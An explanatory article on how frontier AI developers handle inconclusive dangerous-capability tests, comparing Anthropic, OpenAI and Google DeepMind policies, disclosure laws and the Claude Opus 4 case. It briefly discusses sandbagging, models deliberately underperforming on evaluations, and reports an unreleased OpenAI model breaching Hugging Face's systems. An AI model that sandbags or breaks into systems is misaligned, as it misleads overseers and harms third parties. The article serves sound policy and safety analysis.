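# "Cannot rule out" findings and precautionary capability designations in frontier AI safety documents

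## What it means to say a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

AI developers test new models before release for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. These tests are sometimes inconclusive. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the most severe grade on its scale, in an unreleased model named Astra. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra had this ability, but the announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), listed new restrictions on the company's own work with the model.

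A "cannot rule out" finding is a conclusion that the evidence does not show whether a model has crossed a defined danger level. A developer makes a precautionary designation when it applies the stronger protections anyway, treating the model as if it had crossed that level. Anthropic did this in May 2025, followed by OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in August.

### Thresholds, policies and tests

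The danger levels come from safety policies, which developers write and publish to govern themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, set in advance, at which existing protections no longer suffice and the company must adopt stronger ones. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The corresponding protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), are measures against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

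OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three risk areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at the Critical threshold opens a new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

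Developers report their tests and conclusions in a system card, which they publish with the model (Google calls its version a model card). Most of the tests are proxies, harmless or partial tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity, because no developer will have a novice try to make a pathogen with a model's help. OpenAI gives each of its automated tests an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold but doesn't prove it.

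Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 divides the company's tests into two kinds, one of which is the rule-out test. A low score on a rule-out test is evidence that the model is below the threshold, but a high score does not show that the model is above it. For example, a model must be able to answer hard questions about laboratory work to guide a novice through building a virus, so a model that cannot answer them cannot provide that guidance. A model that answers them all may still be useless to the novice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) notes that the knowledge in such questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm.

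A rule-in test is one on which a high score is evidence that the model has crossed the capability threshold. It is harder to pass than a rule-out test, requires consistent success, and usually involves an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with the model than with only other resources. Such trials are hard to run, and most of Anthropic's tests in 2025 were rule-out tests. As models improve, they pass more of the tests on which a low score would have shown they were below the threshold, while few tests exist that could show they have crossed it.

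A single test can have one cutoff for ruling a capability out and another for ruling it in. On two long virology exercises, Anthropic took a score under 50% as ruling the capability out, a score over 80% as ruling it in, and anything between as a reason to look further. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, between the cutoffs both times. Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the capability threshold, based on all its evaluations, including probing by outside biosecurity experts. The cutoffs therefore do not determine the conclusion alone, and OpenAI's framework likewise provides for "holistic judgment" in addition to scores.

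### The finding and the decision

Testing a model against a capability threshold can show that the model has crossed it, show that it has not, or leave the question open. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not have High capability in cybersecurity, but forecast that models would soon reach that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had crossed a capability threshold, three and a half weeks after saying it could not tell whether the model had done so.

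Each of these conclusions applies to one model and one threshold, so a single model can receive several. In the mid-2026 card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic found that the model did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but treated it as having the lower of two chemical and biological capabilities.

A model can be "undetermined" because it is close to a threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, placed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think at an early alert level for CBRN help, a score meant to give warning before a model reaches the actual threshold. A model can also be undetermined because the tests are poor. Anthropic allowed for this in a footnote to its 2025 policy, where it anticipates a long period when it cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, even though models are not demonstrably close to a threshold.

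Even when tests leave open whether a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards, such as a filter against weapons questions. A developer with an undetermined finding therefore has to make a separate statement about protections and justify it separately. The justification depends on the test results, the harm a wrong guess would do in either direction, the burden of the safeguards, and whatever the safety policy requires in cases of doubt. Anthropic's policy required the company to act as though a model had surpassed the threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI's framework allows its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews the test results, to ask for deeper research before it makes a recommendation, and commits the company to begin work on safeguards once a model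 looks likely to cross a threshold.

Google DeepMind kept the two statements apart with unusual clarity. Its model card for Deep Think has a column headed "CCL reached?", where CCL stands for "critical capability level", the company's term for a capability threshold. In the CBRN entry, the company writes that more evaluation is needed to determine this and, after a semicolon, that mitigations are in place. The first statement is about the model, while the second is about what Google has done.

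OpenAI took precautions with Astra before it had a firm finding about what the model could do. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) described the evidence on Astra as still preliminary, but the company was already monitoring every use of the model with software tools and keeping a significant number of research jobs on hold. Those measures could not count as evidence that Astra had Critical capability, and OpenAI did not present them as such. The same holds for any precautionary designation. Citing the protections on a model as proof of what it can do confuses the decision to take precautions with a finding about capability. A critic can therefore agree that the tests on a model were inconclusive and still think the protections excessive or too weak.

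### Four wordings

Most of the confusion about these documents comes from four phrases that make claims about different things but sound like stronger and weaker versions of the same claim.

Saying that a model "has reached", "meets" or "crosses" a threshold is a claim about the model itself. A developer who makes this claim needs evidence that the model can do what the threshold describes, and later evidence could prove the developer wrong. OpenAI used "has reached" for Astra after expert-led tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into a working attack. The claim also triggers whatever the developer's policy requires at that threshold. For Critical capability, OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

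A developer that says a model "is treated as" reaching a capability threshold commits to the protections that go with that threshold, without taking a position on what the model can do. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf, in July 2025, it decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI applied the label to the launch rather than to the model. Outsiders can hold the company to this commitment by asking whether the protections are running and whether they work.

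"We have no definitive evidence" means only that the developer lacks conclusive proof of the capability. It would be true of a system that plainly lacks the capability, but it could also be true of one for which the developer has substantial suggestive evidence, so the wording alone is no reason for reassurance.

"We cannot rule out" also describes the evidence. It means that the developer has not shown that the model is below the threshold. If the developer made a serious attempt to show this, the phrase is more informative than a report that definitive evidence is absent, because it means that tests that could have shown the model to be below the threshold did not do so. Without such an attempt, the phrase is uninformative, because a company that runs no tests cannot rule out anything. The phrase also doesn't specify a probability. OpenAI gave none for Astra on 7 August, and its statement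 would have been true whether the chance that the model had reached the threshold was one in fifty or nine in ten.

"No definitive evidence" and "cannot rule out" describe an undetermined finding, while "treated as" reports the decision that followed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, uses all three phrases within two sentences on cybersecurity. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, which the company considered necessary but not sufficient for High capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then posted that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quoted both the more cautious wording and Altman's, and explained Altman's as a statement of what OpenAI believed the model was good enough to do. Altman's post and Fortune's explanation had together turned a decision about safeguards into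 a belief about the model. OpenAI returned to the narrower wording in September, when it called the February release the first model it had "treated as" High in cybersecurity.

A developer can go from treating a model as having a dangerous capability to judging that it does without changing its safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capability, roughly the ability to help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. In the card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model has that capability. It released the companion model, Claude Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards carried over from an earlier Fable model. A reader who looked only at the safeguards would have missed that Anthropic was now making a much stronger claim about the model's capability.

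### What a complete record contains

To judge a determination, an outsider needs to know the threshold, the evidence and its gaps, the elicitation effort, the reason for the decision, and the condition for revisiting it.

A "cannot rule out" finding has to state the threshold in its exact terms, because similar-sounding thresholds differ. Both Anthropic and OpenAI ask whether a model helps people with modest training make biological weapons, but Anthropic's 2025 system card measures that help against the tools available in 2023, while OpenAI's framework measures it against those of 2021. The finding also has to include the evidence, which means the tests, the scores, and the cutoffs the developer chose before seeing the scores. Finally, it has to describe what the tests leave out, as the GPT-5.3-Codex system card does for its three cyber tests. One covers only isolated skills and scripted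 attack paths, another covers only web applications, and the most realistic, a simulated computer network, has no defenders who might notice the intruder and interfere.

Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. A low score means little unless the testers describe how they did this, because they may not have tried hard enough. Developers often test a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so that they do not mistake refusal for inability. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get from the model.

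A developer should explain why this uncertainty leads to these protections and what would change its decision. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it would keep evaluating the model and might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. That is a real condition, but Anthropic set no date and named no test result that would meet it. Google DeepMind wrote in August 2025 that its final assessment of Deep Think required further study, also without giving a date. Almost a year later, Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that Google had not yet reached a critical capability level, and cited the evaluations it runs throughout development.

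Anthropic's documents on Opus 4 contain all six parts, spread over a system card and a separate report on the protections, though they omit some sensitive thresholds and results. The Astra announcement of 7 August is much less complete. It gives the threshold and the protective measures and refers to internal evaluations and expert assessments, but it contains no scores, no account of what the tests missed and nothing on elicitation. OpenAI published it the day after reaching the conclusion, which partly explains the omissions, and supplied results in September. An early, incomplete notice is probably more useful to outsiders than a full one that arrives after release.

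### The main determinations, May 2025 to late 2026

By early 2026, undetermined findings had become frequent enough that Anthropic gave the condition a name. In February, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic replaced its policy that month, and some of its later conclusions take a different form. For Claude Opus 4.8, the overall conclusion in Anthropic (2026) was that catastrophic risk from releasing the model remained low with the current protections, whereas earlier cards had led with a finding about a threshold.

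| Date | Developer | Model | Subject | Determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons | Cannot rule out; ASL-3 protections applied |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent | Biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence; treated as High |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN weapons | More evaluation needed; mitigations in place |
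| November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Cybersecurity | Does not reach High |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Cannot rule out; treated as High |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Overall risk | Catastrophic risk low with current protections |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Chemical and biological weapons | Treated as CB-1; judged below CB-2 (novel weapons), less clearly than before |
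| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Automated AI research | Does not cross |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra | Cybersecurity | Cannot rule out Critical; controls tightened |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra | Cybersecurity | Meets Critical |
| Second half of 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Chemical and biological weapons | Has CB-1; short of CB-2, with some uncertainty |

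## Rules on who must prove what, and what must be written down

Two developers can get the same inconclusive test result and reach opposite decisions because their safety policies differ on who has to prove what. Some policies let a developer keep lighter protections only if it shows that the model is safe. Others require heavier protections only once there is evidence that the model is dangerous.

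Suppose a developer recruits 40 people with basic training in biology to attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles one step in making a weapon. Half can use the model, and the other half have only the internet. Nine of the 20 people with the model succeed (45%), against five of the 20 without it (25%), so the model appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. The developer has set the danger level at a rise of 30 points. With so few participants, however, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 49.

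The same trial can correctly lead to different decisions under different rules. Under a "prove it is safe" rule, the developer has to exclude a rise of 30 points or more. It can't, because 49 is above 30, so it applies the stronger protections. Under a "prove it is dangerous" rule, somebody has to show that the rise is at least 30 points. Nobody can, because the data are compatible with no effect, so the developer releases the model with ordinary protections.

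If 400 people took part and the success rates stayed the same, the interval would shrink to between 11 and 29 points. The whole range would then be below 30, so both rules would allow the lighter protections. The choice of rule therefore matters most when the evidence is weak. It also affects how much evidence a developer has reason to collect, because a company that wants the lighter protections has to pay for the larger trial only under "prove it is safe".

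### Anthropic: showing that a model falls short

Through version 2.2, Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was safe, rather than requiring someone to show that it was dangerous. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and stayed in force until February 2026, when a policy built around overall risk replaced it. The glossary defines ASL-3 in the same way, as the safeguards required "when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". ASL-2 was the default set of protections that every Anthropic model had to meet.

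Anthropic didn't examine every model in full. It first assessed whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had received a full examination. A model met this standard if its scores on automated tests in risky fields corresponded to at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that converts better performance into the extra training computation that would have produced it. A model also met the standard if six months of improvements in finetuning and prompting had accumulated. Anthropic used a time limit because it couldn't measure the effect of those improvements directly. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of applying the policy, could order a full examination anyway. A model that met none of these conditions needed no further testing. The burden of proof was therefore reversed at this stage, because the earlier conclusion stood unless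 there was some sign of greater ability.

In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold unless there were surprising advances in "widely accessible" ways of improving a finished model, meaning methods open to a moderately resourced group. The claim therefore covered how others might improve the model in the following months as well as what it could already do when tested. Anthropic accounted for later improvements because customers might finetune the model through its products, or someone might steal it.

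The policy divided the demonstration into four parts:

- **Threat models.** Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential routes to harm, and that no route it had left untested carried a substantial amount of risk.
- **Evaluations.** The tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers also had to check that a low score came from the model and not from a fault in the test.
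- **Elicitation.** Researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's had to try to get useful help from the model and fail. They had to use a helpful-only version, and at minimum finetune it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.
- **Forecasting.** Anthropic had to estimate informally how far further training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next full round of tests.

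A weakness in any one part could make the whole demonstration fail. Anthropic could not make the case, no matter how low the scores were, if it had overlooked a plausible route to a weapon or elicited the model carelessly.

The capability decision came next, ideally within about a month of the finding that the model was notably more capable. If the demonstration succeeded, the default protections stayed. If it failed, the policy committed Anthropic to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold." Anthropic then had to upgrade to the ASL-3 protections and assess the model against the next threshold, which for weapons was substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. This follow-up assessment used the same procedure, so Anthropic again had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

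The policy also covered what Anthropic would do if the ASL-3 protections were not ready. It could use quicker interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers, if they gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model of similar or greater ability until the security measures were in place. These rules applied to every model that required ASL-3, including one that required it only because of doubt about its abilities. Anthropic expected to rarely need the harsher measures.

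#### Who wrote, criticised and signed the finding

The policy called for a Capability Report containing the test results and the argument that the threshold was sufficiently far away. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision. If they decided to release the model, they had to share the decision, the report and the feedback on it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. They had to do this before the decision took effect, but the policy did not require the board's or the trust's consent.

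According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the biology team, the cyber team and a new team called Takeoff Intel tested the model and summarised their findings. A separate group, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report before the two executives made their determination, and gave feedback again on the final version. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the results. Where versions of the model from different points in training had different strengths, Anthropic took the cautious approach of compiling every score that any of them had achieved.

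An appointed critic is a strength because someone other than the report's writers has the job of finding flaws in it. But everyone with a formal role in the decision worked for Anthropic, and the chief executive, who had to be convinced that a model was safe enough for lighter protections, also ran the company that would sell it. The policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers would judge only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

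#### How far is "sufficiently far"?

The biggest uncertainty in the rule was what "sufficiently" meant. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and the danger level. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict the right buffer size precisely. In a review of the policy's first year published at the same time, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

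The October 2024 version also replaced tests fixed in advance with an argued case that the model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic's reason was that fixed tests might miss new risks or be much stricter than the danger warranted. This is a fair point, since tests went out of date quickly. But an argued case is harder for outsiders to check than a number, because people who agree about every score can still disagree about whether a model is "sufficiently" far away.

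The rule applied only to capabilities that had a threshold. Version 2.2 set none for offensive cyber operations and only listed them for ongoing assessment, so doubt about a model's hacking ability did not trigger ASL-3. For automated AI research, Anthropic got the margin by using an easier test. It would accept that a model was below the threshold if the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, because a model that failed at those could hardly replace a researcher.

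### OpenAI: a committee, indicative scores and no default

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires testing for any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not already address. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which decides what to do next.

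The framework lists three options. The group can determine that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. It can determine that the model has not crossed the threshold, which the framework allows when the scores stay below their indicative thresholds. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attempts by human experts to extract dangerous help, or a laboratory study by an outside organisation. The framework has no instruction for a deep dive that leaves the question open. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a conclusion that is not on the list. This did not breach the framework, which introduces the three options as things the next steps "can include", but the framework gave little guidance on what should follow.

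If the indicative scores are low, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action, but if they are high, it must still decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or the tests were too easy to mean much.

Read literally, OpenAI's framework is closer to a "prove it is dangerous" rule than Anthropic's policy was. It requires safeguards before release for systems that "reach" or "cross" the High threshold, and no clause extends this requirement to systems that only might have reached it. Other passages are more cautious. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards early. It also says that it takes the uncertainty of elicitation into account, but does not explain how.

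The framework is more specific about sandbagging, which is when a model does worse in a test than it would in real use. If testers can't overcome the problem, one suggested response is to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. This is the same logic as "prove it is safe", since the developer plans for the worst result the evidence allows. But OpenAI applied it only to sandbagging, and not to other causes of doubt, such as a trial with too few participants.

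In practice OpenAI went further than its text required, beginning with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It wrote the practice down ten months later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. There OpenAI reports having treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence. OpenAI gives this past practice as an example of how it uses safety margins, whereas Anthropic's clause began with "we will". A regulator would probably find it harder to hold OpenAI to an example than to a promise. The Preparedness Framework, which contained no equivalent sentence, remained the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, as OpenAI (2026) stressed when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026.

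#### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and leadership makes the decisions. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. Leadership can reject the group's recommendations or act without them, and the framework says the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's board therefore has a more explicit power over individual findings than Anthropic's policy gave Anthropic's board, but OpenAI has no designated critic comparable to Alignment Stress Testing. The advisory group may seek independent expert opinion but doesn't have to.

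Because so much is left to judgment, the wording of the thresholds matters a good deal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, criticizes the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice for the safeguards against misuse. The advisory group can therefore be unsure what a model can do, whether that ability meets the definition, and whether the safeguards are good enough. The framework leaves all three questions to the same group and the same executives.

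#### The promised rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connected the change both to Astra and to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework.

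Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on the developer during training, well before release. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

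### Google DeepMind: an alarm set below the danger level

Google DeepMind handles doubt by setting an "alert threshold" below a critical capability level. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), "early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to the critical level, and the threshold is meant to flag a model that might reach that level before Google runs the next full assessment. The distance between the threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer. If progress is fast enough to make the buffer too small, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold.

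In the invented trial, Google might set its alert threshold at a rise of 15 points. The measured rise of 20 would then trigger the alert, and nobody would first have to establish whether the true rise was above 30.

After an alert, Google analyzes how close the model is to the critical level and how much risk it poses, with outside experts if needed, and then makes a response plan. Google writes that mitigations will be central to most such plans, but if it finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may consist of updating the alert threshold instead. This is sensible where the original threshold was a bad guess, but it also lets the developer change the threshold after a model has reached it. Since the framework doesn't specify how large the buffer should be, an outsider would have trouble telling whether the change was justified.

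In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was partway through this procedure. It had triggered the CBRN alarm, but Google had not finished the analysis. This stage is normal in a system with early alarms, but the framework sets no deadline for leaving it, so a developer could keep a model there indefinitely as long as the protections stayed in place.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, reached the corresponding alert threshold for cybersecurity. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' policy documents, Google said that the model had not reached the critical level and that mitigations remained active. A developer can therefore report an alert while leaving open whether the model has reached the critical level, as Google did for Deep Think, or while concluding that it has not.

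In the part of its framework on accepting risk, Google deems the risk from a model acceptable if its assessment "indicates" that the model has reached none of the defined levels, and sets conditions for models that have reached one. The framework has no rule for a model whose assessment indicates neither. On a strict reading, the risk from a model like Deep Think would not be acceptable under the first rule, because nothing yet indicated that the model was below the level. On a lenient reading, the risk would be acceptable until something indicated that the model had reached the level.

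Two practices make the gap less serious. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying mitigations before models reach a critical level as a standard part of development. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels", which mark significant risks at a lower level of ability than the critical ones. Even if it is unclear whether a model has reached a critical level, it may clearly have reached a tracked one, and would then get proportionate protections. Google has defined tracked levels for CBRN weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not yet for cybersecurity.

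Google says its evaluations have to be conservative because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities than Google put into testing for them. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try significantly harder than it does. When evaluating that ability, it may also use evidence of how much its own research has sped up.

Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. This criticism applies most strongly when a result is undetermined, because that is where the framework's text gives the least guidance and leaves the most to the company's judgment.

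Safety policies do not always specify what a developer will do if it cannot determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Of those three developers' policies, only Anthropic's stated what the company would do in that case.

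### What has to be written down

The companies' own policies promise to publish some safety information. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its Capability Reports when it released a model, and to notify the US government if a model required more than the default protections. A precautionary designation would also lead to this notice, because the "act as though" clause could require those stronger protections. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its evaluations in each risk area and its reasons for releasing a model, though it may redact or summarise them. Google has published separate reports on its framework, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). None of these promises specifically includes a statement of how uncertain the company is.

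The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring one. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in the assessment, including the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. They explain the margin and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable in a Model Report to the EU's AI Office.

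OpenAI's governance framework, for example, commits the company to documenting in a report why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. For its most capable models, OpenAI will consider every six months whether the report needs an update. The conditions are probably the most useful part for a "cannot rule out" finding, since readers can learn from them what would reopen the question. But the full report goes to a regulator, and the public has to rely on what the company puts in its system card.

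California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is less demanding on this point. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. They do not have to state how confident they are in those results. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company would be taking a legal risk if it claimed on flimsy evidence to have ruled out a capability. It would be harder to catch a company that reported its scores but left out their weaknesses.

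New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but neither duty requires them to state their uncertainty. The Illinois law adds independent audits of large developers. Auditors could be valuable because they may see evidence that the public doesn't. But an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own framework can only enforce what the framework contains. If the framework has no rule for undetermined results, the auditor has little basis for checking how the company handled them.

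The most detailed requests come from STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025. It asks developers to describe how they elicited the model's capabilities, give the statistical uncertainty of the scores, and explain how the results led to the overall conclusion. For the invented trial, a developer could report only that 45% of people succeeded with the model and 25% without it, a gain of 20 points, which is below the danger level of 30. To follow STREAM, it would also have to report that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 49.

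## Claude Opus 4: protections activated before the question was settled

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, which it had never applied to a model before. The company had not established that Opus 4 needed them. After releasing a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February, it had decided to use them on its next top model.

### A decision taken one model early

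Sonnet 3.7 stayed under the default protections. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic judged the model "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds, but access to it roughly doubled people's scores in two trials on planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had 12 hours across two days to write a plan. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of the model without its safeguards. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic's employees averaged 27% and 57%. One employee reached 91%. The increase was below the 2.8-fold level that Anthropic regarded as acceptable, and even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

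On a long virology exercise, Sonnet 3.7 scored 69.7%, an inconclusive result between Anthropic's cutoffs of 50% and 80%. The testers and Anthropic's internal critics argued over several rounds before the company reached its conclusion. Anthropic also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after the launch to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were required, and to start improving them while they were in use.

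This makes it hard to tell which rule put the protections in place. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions its duty to apply ASL-3 to any model that it could not show to be far enough below the threshold, but justifies the decision by the policy's permission to "err on the side of caution" and use more protection than it was sure it needed. The result was the same for users, but because Anthropic had already volunteered to apply the protections, Opus 4 is weaker evidence than it seems that the compulsory rule could constrain the company.

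### The threshold

The capability threshold, which Anthropic calls CBRN-3, has two wordings. The main table of Anthropic's policy defines it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The activation report quotes it as significant assistance in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons.

The first wording requires a model to help with both getting a weapon and using it, while under the second, a lot of help with one part might be enough. The difference could have mattered for Opus 4, which gave much better help than earlier models with some parts of the process but still did badly on others.

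### The evidence

Anthropic repeated the planning trial for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with groups of eight to ten contractors. The contractors had up to two days to draft a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the group with only the internet, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4, each with a margin of 11 to 13 points. Scores were 1.70 times as high with Sonnet 4 as with the internet alone, and 2.53 times as high with Opus 4.

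Anthropic had considered the risk acceptable if this ratio was 2.8 or below, and expected significant additional risk if it was 5 or above. These cutoffs came from an analysis of real-world threats. Anthropic applied similar ones to written plans to be conservative, since writing a plan requires no materials or laboratory skill.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower cutoff, so on this number alone Anthropic could have ruled the capability out. It decided that the ratio was too close to the cutoff, which was sensible with groups this small. If the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have produced a ratio of 2.8.

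No model could have reached the upper cutoff, a ratio of 5. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even flawless plans from everyone else would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also listed an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which may correspond to the 80% average score it had earlier chosen as a sign of ASL-3 capability. If so, Opus 4 fell 17 points short. All the participants made critical errors, whether or not they had a model.

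The ratio also depended on the rubric. Deloitte had updated it since the previous round, which lowered Sonnet 3.7's result from about 2.1 to 1.53. The two original system cards therefore show a rise from about 2.1 to 2.53, but under the updated rubric the rise is from 1.53 to 2.53.

Despite its faults, this was more than other developers had published. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven AI companies that had reported a human uplift trial.

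Anthropic ran several other biological tests at the ASL-3 level, with conflicting results:

| Test | Anthropic's cutoff | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon acquisition plans | 2.8× or less acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology exercise 1 | Under 50% rules out; over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology exercise 2 | Under 50% rules out; over 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
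| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Expert level on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Laboratory skills questions | Human level on all four sets | Reached on three | Close on three |
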